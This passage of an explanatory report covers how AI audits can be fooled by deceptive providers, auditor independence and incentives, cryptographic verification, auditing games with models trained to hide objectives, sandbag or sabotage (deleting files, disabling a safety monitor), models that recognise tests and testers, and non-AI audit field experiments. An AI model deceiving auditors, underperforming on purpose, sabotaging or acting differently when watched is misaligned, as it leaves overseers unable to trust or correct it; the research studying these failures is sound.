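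*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam ads that came up. Those ads disappeared in Japan, but the regulators could no longer tell from their searches how common scam ads were.

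In an audit with 200 people in each of two groups, changing one answer moves a group's selection rate by half a percentage point. Godinot and colleagues point out that a company could therefore hide a one-point excess over the permitted gap between the groups' rates by changing only two of the 400 answers.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor whose only source is the company's own interface cannot detect a manipulation that meets the fairness standard. A dishonest company can return exactly the answers that an honest, fair company would have given, so asking more questions through the same interface does not help. The auditor can establish that the interface complies, but this may be of little use to applicants if the company decides their cases differently.

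Outside knowledge can help an auditor detect manipulated answers if it stays secret. An auditor might hold a set of applications that experts have already graded, and become suspicious if the tool's answers differ too much from the experts'. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that this fails if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. A public set of test questions is therefore a poor defence against a company that wants to cheat.

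A company can also answer every question truthfully and then change its model, as long as the new model gives the same answers if the auditor asks again. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied this case for models flexible enough to fit any data. Such a model's answers to one set of questions don't limit its answers to others, so no method of choosing questions gives more protection than a random sample. They conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

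These are all worst-case results. They assume a company will cheat whenever it can, and they don't show how many companies would. But an audit is supposed to convince people who don't already trust the company, so its design should not depend on the company's honesty.

One remedy is to hide from the company which answers the auditor checks. In the 2026 design by Godinot and colleagues, the company first answers a large pool of cases. The auditor then retrieves a random subset of the answers using a cryptographic method that conceals the selection. To be confident of passing, a cheating company has to falsify answers across the whole pool, which makes it easier to catch. In the team's calculations, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but the chance stayed very low for a dataset where the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool.

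deVadoss would draw the sample from the tool's real traffic. The auditor picks the cases at random in advance, publishes a sealed cryptographic record of the choice, and opens it once the tool has acted. The tool cannot behave better on the audited cases because it cannot tell which ones they are. Someone still has to judge afterwards whether each answer was right, and if the company does that, it can cheat at this stage instead. deVadoss has tested the idea only on synthetic data.

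### Comparing the audit with live behaviour

If the company won't allow such a design, the auditor can look for a second source of the system's outputs. For a hiring tool, this might be an employer's own copy of the grades that applicants received. The auditor can then submit the same applications through the official test connection and compare the grades.

If the two differ in a share d of all cases, the chance that n random checks find at least one difference is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. If they differ in 1% of cases, 100 checks find a difference with a probability of about 63%, and 300 checks with about 95%. If they differ in one case in 1,000, 300 checks find a difference only about 26% of the time. A clean result therefore limits how common differences are likely to be, but it can't show that there are none. These probabilities also assume that the company can't recognise the checks. If it spots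 half of them and answers those truthfully, the 95% falls to about 78%.

Real sources rarely match this closely. In a test on census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues linked their two sources by guessing people's gender from their names, which was right 94.2% of the time. With that error rate, 300 checks of an honest company would produce about 17 mismatches. Manipulation in 1% of cases would raise the number to about 20, but chance alone typically moves it by about 4, so the auditor would need far more checks or better records to detect the manipulation. The auditor must also estimate the error rate without the company's help, because a company that can inflate that estimate can hide its manipulation among the expected mismatches.

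The revised version of their paper gives a real example from the 2024 European Parliament elections, when researchers found large discrepancies between what TikTok's official data connection returned and what its public interface showed. They could notice this only because they had access to both. A discrepancy doesn't prove deceit, because the software may have changed between the two readings. Logs that record which version produced each answer help auditors distinguish a software change from deceit.

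### Three kinds of independence

Auditors increasingly use AI to examine AI, which makes their independence harder to define. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) presents a protocol for auditing AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. The protocol grades independence by who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence.

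| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared components | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same AI model, version and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with outside witnesses, which expose later changes |
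| 3 | An auditor whom a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays | No shared AI component, plus fixed-rule checks that anyone can rerun | Records from protected hardware, which also expose fabrication at the source |

Ghanem and Al-Bander set the overall grade at the lowest of the three, reasoning that one weakness is enough to produce a false good result. A regulator's auditor who relies on the audited company's own AI model and the system's own account gets 0, however strong the legal mandate. The grades are rough, and audits with the same overall grade perform very differently in their model, so they want all three published. The model's detection rates follow from values they chose, and nobody has yet measured the real rates.

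Shared components matter because two reviewers with the same blind spots add less than their number suggests. If reviewers A and B miss shares p_A and p_B of all faults, the share that both miss is

p_A p_B + ρ√[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, they jointly miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Out of 1,000 faults, reviewer A misses 200 in both cases, but B now catches only 80 of those instead of 160.

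Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. With a correlation of 0.5 between reviewers, even an unlimited number carry no more information than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, though the judges were rating AI-generated text, so the figure may not apply to audits. People share blind spots too, since some problems are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software, and the versions failed together much more often than would be expected by chance.

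Good evidence can also be incomplete. A company that keeps verified records of web pages found that, for 74 of 3,413 addresses, its software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. A valid signature on such a record would show that nobody had altered it, but part of the page would still be missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want important records to include a statement of what was left out.

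### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the audited organisation pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. This gives the auditor a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose it expects $1 million of future profit from a client, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. Leniency is then worth $300,000 in expected profit. If the public has a 5% chance of discovering a lenient report, and discovery would cost the auditor $4 million in lawsuits and lost business, the expected cost is $200,000. Leniency doesn't require bribery, since staff may give the client the benefit of the doubt on close questions.

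However, reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict, because a report from an auditor known to be lax is worth less to the client. This works best where readers eventually find out who was right, but a biased grade may never be discovered. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They also say that the organisations that assess AI are currently funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier AI companies.

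A company that can choose which audit results to publish may get an unacceptable system passed even if every auditor is honest. Suppose such a system has a 5% chance of passing any one audit by luck. If the company commissions ten separate audits and publishes only the best result, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one pass. deVadoss makes the same point about systems that fail, leave the market and come back for a new audit. Tightening the standard at each attempt would keep the risk down, but eventually good systems would struggle to pass too.

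Three proposed remedies attack different parts of this, and each has costs:

- **Random assignment.** A public body draws the auditor by lot, so a harsh report no longer loses the client. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat has tested this as part of a package. In frontier AI, few organisations can test for something like help with biological weapons, so the draw may pick one without the skills. The company also has to reveal secrets to someone it didn't choose, and a new auditor has to learn the system from scratch.
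- **Pooled fees.** Companies pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors. Someone then has to set the price, and a flat fee rewards auditors who do as little as possible. If the industry runs the fund, the old pressure may return in a weaker form.
- **A ban on shopping for auditors.** Companies register each audit before it starts, publish every result, and can't dismiss an auditor midway without a good reason. This could trap a company with an incompetent auditor unless it can appeal. It may also discourage companies from inviting outsiders to look for problems early, when they are cheapest to fix.

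Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting insurers pay for audits, since insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk they cover. But an applicant who never learns that a grade was biased will not make a claim, so an insurer may have little interest in finding the bias. Brundage and colleagues say that evidence on the alternatives is limited and that it is unclear which would suit frontier AI.

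Independent pay also doesn't guarantee effort. An auditor who gets the same fee whatever the report says has no reason to flatter the company, but can also collect the fee without working hard. Any of these schemes would need someone to recheck a sample of the audits.

### What cryptographic proofs can and cannot show

Some of the checking can be done by mathematics instead of trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how this works for AI:

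1. The company publishes a commitment, a short digital fingerprint of its model. It can't later pass off a different model under the same fingerprint.
2. It expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations that link the secret weights, the input and the output.
3. It produces a proof that the equations hold. The method uses random challenges, which a false claim would almost certainly fail.
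4. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds, without seeing the weights.

Such a proof can certify that a stated model rated a particular applicant "low", or that this model passed a stated test. Together, these proofs solve part of the switching problem, because applicants could confirm that the auditor tested the same model that rated them. Proofs can also cover training. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes ZKAudit, which can, for example, check for copyrighted training data without revealing the data or the weights.

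The main practical obstacle has been the time it takes to produce proofs. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one system that Xia and colleagues review takes close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass over about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Proving one step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving times are falling quickly, though. *Sable* (2026) reports proofs that take 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than that 13-billion-parameter system, partly because of better hardware. Unlike the older system, it doesn't keep the weights secret. Secure enclaves are much faster, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker.

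Proofs that took less computation would still leave the most important questions open. A proof can show that someone did a calculation correctly even when the input data is false. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers auditors who secretly work with the company and can get valid proofs from false inputs. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) offers certificates that hold only relative to the dataset the company committed to, so auditors need another way to establish that the dataset is authentic.

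A genuine test result may also fail to predict how the model will behave elsewhere. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that a company that knows the test data in advance can build a model that does almost perfectly on it and badly on new cases. Six of the nine certification schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography in those schemes worked, but it certified performance only on one fixed set of data. They propose making the company commit to its model first, then testing the model on fresh data.

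Even such a proof doesn't show whether the test was the right one. A hiring vendor could prove that its tool selects men and women at equal rates, and that the same tool was used to grade every applicant, even if nobody had tested how it treats career gaps.

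## Controlled tests of auditing methods on AI models

Researchers can test an auditing method by giving auditors a model with a known fault, usually one the researchers trained into it, and counting how often the auditors find the fault. No company has to act on the result, so these tests can't show whether audits change a developer's conduct.

### How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

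*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, January 2024) argued that querying a model is not enough. With queries alone, an auditor can't try every possible input or examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it, and may get misleading results if the developer knows the test questions. The paper called for letting auditors inspect a model's internals and fine-tune it (train it a little further), which can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary questions miss. It also called for "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

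Later that year, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur treated black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but did not settle when auditors need more access. They also wrote that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. That claim now looks doubtful because some models respond differently to different testers.

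Two years later, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps with three auditing tasks. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained on cases with known answers and tested on new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues also varied the number of queries and the computing power, measured by the probe's size. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

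| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 | More access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24–72 billion parameters | 100–3,000 per model | About 1,200–30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

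A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as "interview" and "reject". Its fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a classifier gives younger applicants an average score of 0.60 and older ones 0.45, the gap is 0.15. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error in estimating this gap by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

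A fairness gap is a difference between averages of a model's outputs, so the outputs contain everything an auditor needs to measure it. The main obstacle is sampling error. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool gives older applicants lower grades should therefore ask for more graded applications, along with the applicants' ages, before asking for the tool's weights.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a similar input, chosen to flip the answer. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Probes that saw only the final answer stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power they had. This fits the proof by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues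 that an auditor can't detect a well-chosen manipulation through the company's interface alone.

Seeing the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains traces of the input the developer actually used. The total, averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, was still only about 0.69, so many manipulations remained hard to detect even with full access. The developer in this experiment also passed on the hidden layers unaltered. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking several consistent layers would be harder than flipping an answer, but an auditor would need a sophisticated probe to catch the faked layers.

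The lie-detection test used conversations in which a language model had to say whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Lies are presumably easier to recognise inside the model because a confident lie can be worded just like a confident truth.

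### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible if an auditor can trade some of one for more of the other and do the audit equally well. In lie detection, audits with 100 conversations and access to one hidden layer had an average AUROC of 0.92, while those with 3,000 conversations and no access to hidden layers had 0.90. Thirty times as much data therefore nearly made up for the missing access, and on Mistral, one of the four models, it could do so fully. The best audits had both the extra data and access to hidden layers, and reached 0.98.

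This lets auditors and companies negotiate over access. A company that refuses to show its model's internals might agree to many more queries, and a fairness audit would lose little from that trade. But in the manipulation task, no number of queries could help a probe that saw only final answers. A law that guaranteed the same access for every audit would therefore expose more secrets than some audits need while giving others too little access to work. Even for a single task, the minimum access an audit needs depends on the model. With only the text of the replies, the lie detector scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Google's Gemma.

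The exact trade-offs are unlikely to hold elsewhere. The classifiers had five input features and learned from synthetic data, so they were much simpler than software that reads CVs. The paper's charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test cases, which makes the results look better than they are. On the other hand, a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same resources.

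A bigger problem is that the probes learned from labelled examples. The fairness probes were trained on 1,155 models whose gaps the researchers already knew, and the lie detectors on conversations already marked as honest or dishonest. Real auditors rarely have such labels for the system they are auditing. When Goyal and colleagues tested the lie detectors on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, detection was no better than guessing on two models. More training data usually made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned features specific to one kind.

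### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditing game is closer to a real investigation because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. Samuel Marks and co-authors ran an influential one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One group trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to give answers the graders wrongly favoured, and not to admit this. Teams that knew nothing about the objective then tried to find it.

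*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), attributes much of the success to samples of the training data, which the losing team lacked. This weakly supports the case for outside-the-box access. The losing team had neither the training data nor the weights, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. A difference in skill or luck could also explain the result, since only one team lacked both.

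People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that investigated the same model. In one run, it used a tool for reading the model's internals, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning it. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was sticking to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and reading the internals were both essential. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a model that wasn't used in its development.

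Better tools may reduce auditors' need for a model's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into ordinary sentences. AI auditors using it could sometimes find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. They succeeded only 12–15% of the time, but that was four to five times as often as auditors with other tools, according to Dubach (2026) in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*.

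### How often auditors find planted faults

Later tests vary the fault, the auditor and the time allowed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its partners asked a team of three or four people which of five models were deliberately underperforming. At Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed three models that sabotage the company's work with two harmless ones in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* covers the code for AI experiments. In half of the cases, someone had altered the code so that the main finding came out wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests.

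| Test | Auditor | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, without training the models | 3–4 people | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training allowed | Same team | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an AI agent's results | 2 hours | 5 of 5 |
| *Research sabotage in ML codebases* | People with AI help | 2 hours per project | AUROC 0.68 |
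| *Research sabotage in ML codebases* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | AUROC 0.77 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | Claude Haiku 4.5 | A fixed amount of text | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Claude Haiku 4.5 | A fixed amount of text | 58.0% of runs |

The human auditors judged as few as one model in five correctly and as many as all five, mainly because their opponents differed. Treutlein and colleagues tested models that engaged in overt sabotage, such as deleting files or disabling a safety monitor, and had not been trained to hide it. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, a rival team tried to defeat the auditors. Before they could train the models themselves, these auditors missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones, whose odd but innocent behavior looked suspicious. Tossing a coin for each model would have done better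 on average, although one team and five models are too few for a reliable estimate.

Taylor and colleagues found that training worked better than detection. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it couldn't reliably identify the underperforming ones. But evaluators may not need to identify them if they only want to know what a model can do.

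#### What gets lost between finding and reporting

In the game at Anthropic, an AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, then scored them and wrote summaries. It almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but its overall reports exposed only one of the three saboteur models because the evidence was hard to find among thousands of other conversations with milder oddities. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, caught the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores. He estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company and wrote that he would try hard to block its broad deployment. A regulator or customer who received only the summary and average scores would have cleared two of the three.

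Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar gap between having evidence and using it. In two-thirds of the runs where one useful tool was available, their AI auditor never tried it. Another tool showed that a model was tracking the format of programming competitions, a direct clue to its habit of faking solutions to impossible problems. The auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault.

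Tools for reading a model's internals helped this auditor less than its best black-box tools, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. This doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model, now far behind the strongest ones, and a more skilled auditor might get more out of the internals. The scoring was also generous, since a run succeeded if any of ten guesses was right.

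#### The fault matters as much as the method

How a fault gets into a model strongly affects the odds of finding it. Averaged over all the tools, Haiku 4.5 found 51.3% of faults in the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents describing the behaviour. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which were trained on examples of the behaviour and trained more strongly not to confess.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an audit of 163 models with planted biases in a clinical setting. The AI auditor found racial bias most often, gender bias less often and age bias least often. Its success with black-box tools correlated at 0.79 with how readily a model put its bias into words. If this pattern holds for hiring software, an age bias like the one alleged in *Mobley* would be among the harder biases to find, particularly in a tool that produces a grade without reasoning.

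Some models built to test auditing methods barely show the fault planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a check, fixed in advance, to 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an unaltered model. Only seven passed. The new auditing method then worked on all seven, but this result covers only faults already known to be strong. When a model hardly shows its planted behaviour, an auditor who doesn't report it may be describing the model correctly.

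#### False alarms

Most of these tests contain far more faults than an auditor would expect in practice. In the sabotaged-code test, half of the projects were sabotaged, and auditors still found it hard to tell deliberate damage from honest mistakes. An auditor with an AUROC of 0.77 might catch about 70% of sabotaged projects while wrongly flagging 30% of honest ones. If only 10 projects in 1,000 were sabotaged, that auditor would catch 7 and wrongly flag 297, so about 98% of the flags would be false. A developer who had to investigate every flag would soon stop taking them seriously. Such an auditor could still help decide which projects to check more carefully.

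### Models that recognise tests and testers

All of these methods depend on a model behaving the same way during an audit as it does elsewhere. In 2025, researchers from the research training programme MATS and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that language models could distinguish tests from real use nearly as well as people could. The models used clues such as formatting and tended to overestimate how often they were being tested, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. That autumn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to a test of political flattery with "I think you're testing me" (Fortune, 2025).

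Evaluators could at least read a remark like that. Dubach reports that Anthropic's tool for translating a model's internals into text later found awareness of being tested in 26% of transcripts from a standard programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. These translations call for some caution, because they resemble an inner voice partly as a result of the tool's training, which started from text that another Claude model wrote when asked to imagine a model's thoughts.

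In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, an independent nonprofit laboratory, tested whether models also respond to who is asking. For *User awareness in frontier models*, they gave Claude the names, email addresses and backgrounds of 280 users: 70 well-known AI figures, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. Every user presented the same problems, and the user's identity should not have affected the answers.

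Compared with ordinary users, the well-known AI figures got slightly more cautious answers:

- Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said it would in an ethical dilemma was 1.4 percentage points lower.
- Its confidence that it could solve hard problems was 1.5 points lower.
- It graded other AI answers 0.11 points lower out of 10.
- It reasoned before answering 4 points more often on the ethical dilemmas, and 10 points more often on borderline harmful requests.

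Effects for individual users could be much larger than the averages. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence on the ethical dilemmas fell by 5 points and the share of its answers with reasoning rose by 25 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. In a separate comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to her than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Zhong and colleagues think this almost certainly arose by accident in training.

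Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard against behaviour that shifts with the user's identity. Among older models, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

An average shift of 1.5 points hardly matters for many audits, such as a comparison of 100 applicants per group, where the margin of error is 14 points. Claude also didn't refuse well-known AI figures more or less often on average. The study mostly measured answers to fixed prompts, and Zhong and colleagues chose their main tasks after a pilot found an effect in those tasks but not in several others. These numbers may therefore overstate how sensitive a typical AI system is to its users.

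The results are more worrying for tests of rare and serious misbehaviour. A model might behave well for evaluators it recognises and badly for a particular politician, and a test with invented names would miss both differences. Privileged access could make this worse. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, might use a company email address, which Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, shows to the model. Invented employees of AI organisations produced shifts in the same direction as the famous researchers, though smaller.

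Auditors can reduce the problem by repeating each test under many identities, including real ones where that is lawful and ethical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, would go further and sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't appear to know it is being checked. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random interactions doesn't let evaluators anticipate problems, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Both points are valid, because samples of real use can reveal that a test was unrepresentative, but only artificial tests can safely show what a model would do in a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

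### From planted faults to faults nobody planted

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what auditors should find. If the auditors miss it, their method can miss faults of that kind, so a clean report based on the same method deserves less trust. Finding the fault shows only that the method can work. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but researchers can't conclude that the agents find 70% of the faults in a commercial model without knowing that real faults resemble the planted ones.

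Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one bad behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, whereas a fault that develops over the whole of training may be more diffuse. Auditors in an auditing game also know that somebody has probably planted something, and stop when they find it. But planting a fault can also remove clues. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so it was useless to look for a plan in the models' written reasoning, where a model that decided by itself to underperform might reveal one.

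Some audits therefore look for faults that nobody planted. The agents that Anthropic tested on planted behaviours also found real ones, which Anthropic described in its published assessment of Claude 4. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs across 17 scenarios that gave them an incentive for sabotage. Many of these cases arose because a model pursued its goal or played its role too eagerly. The percentage doesn't measure how often the models commit sabotage in ordinary use. Anthropic advised caution about the frequency estimates from a similar search in summer 2026, because it had looked for striking failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. A model that scores better may simply not have faced the version of the scenario in which it would have failed.

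Without an answer key, auditors can't count the faults they missed, but they can sometimes estimate the number. Suppose two auditors search the same model separately. One finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The first auditor therefore found two-thirds of the faults that the second did. If she also found two-thirds of all the faults, the model has about 30, and the two auditors have found 25 of them. This estimate assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, and it will be too low if the auditors tend to miss the same ones.

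## Field experiments on audits and citizen monitoring outside AI

Finding a fault in an AI model doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix it. To learn whether scrutiny changes developers' conduct, researchers would ideally audit some developers, chosen at random, and compare their later behaviour with that of the rest. This is hard with frontier developers because there are so few. Suppose auditors examined three of six companies, chosen at random. Even if audits did nothing, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three audited companies behaved better than all three others.

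Economists and political scientists have run large randomised trials of audits and citizen monitoring in villages, factories and clinics, where trials are easier to run because there are hundreds of them. None of these trials involved AI, so their relevance depends on how closely AI oversight resembles the oversight of a road, a factory or a clinic.

### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme funded the projects, which cost about $8,900 on average. In each village, a team bought the materials and hired the workers, and it had to account for its spending at an open village meeting before it received the next instalment. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects.

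Before construction began, officials in 283 villages learned that the agency would definitely audit them and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Olken randomly assigned these audits to whole subdistricts, because officials in neighbouring villages might otherwise have expected an audit too.

He also tested two ways of increasing participation. In some villages, his team handed out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited, and the village head usually decides whom to invite. In other villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and a member of the research team read a summary of the replies at the meeting.

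Olken measured missing money independently of the government's auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some sand is always lost during construction, so his team built four short test roads from known quantities of material to measure how much the engineers would miss. On average, about 24% of the money was missing.

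The table shows how each measure changed the share of money missing from the road, in percentage points.

| Measure | Whole road | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5 | −7.8 | −7.7 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | +1.4 | −18.7 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.8 | −9.9 |

Audits reduced missing spending on the road from 27.7% to 19.2%. If audits had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger when the analysis includes culverts and other small works beside the road, but in one version the reduction for the road alone is only 4.8 percentage points. Per village, the audits cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

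The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, since villages that auditors visited only after construction did about as well as those they also visited during it.

Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but mostly missing receipts or ignored procedures, which rarely prove theft. Officials therefore had more to fear from voters than from prosecutors. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

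Some officials may also have switched to a form of corruption that the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken found some signs of favouritism but couldn't rule out that officials hired relatives because they worked harder.

The invitations increased attendance by about 40% but had little effect on overall spending because they reduced only missing wages. A common trick was to persuade villagers to work unpaid and then bill the project for their labour. A worker who exposed this could claim the wages, whereas a villager who exposed missing gravel would take all the risk and share the benefit with the whole village. Villagers' suspicions of corruption also matched overpricing of materials better than missing wages, which suggests that they had weaker reasons to act on missing materials,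 not that they knew less about them.

The comment forms made meetings more likely to take serious action, such as demanding money back, but such action remained rare. The forms reduced missing spending by roughly 5 to 9 points when schools handed them out, but had no clear effect when neighbourhood heads did. The heads seem to have given them mostly to people who already approved of the project.

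Participation may also work better without a guaranteed audit. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a working paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, built on Olken's experiment and found that participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without a guaranteed audit, but not in villages with one. They argue that a credible audit can discourage citizens from checking for themselves. If they are right, Olken's averages understate what participation can achieve alone. But the finding comes from splitting the villages into groups of only about 100 each, so it is less certain than the main effect of audits.

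### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The auditors in Indonesia worked for the government and did not depend on the villages for business. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants have had to hire and pay their own auditors since 1996. These auditors measure pollution three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator.

Auditors needed certification, could lose it for false reports, and could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Even under these rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000.

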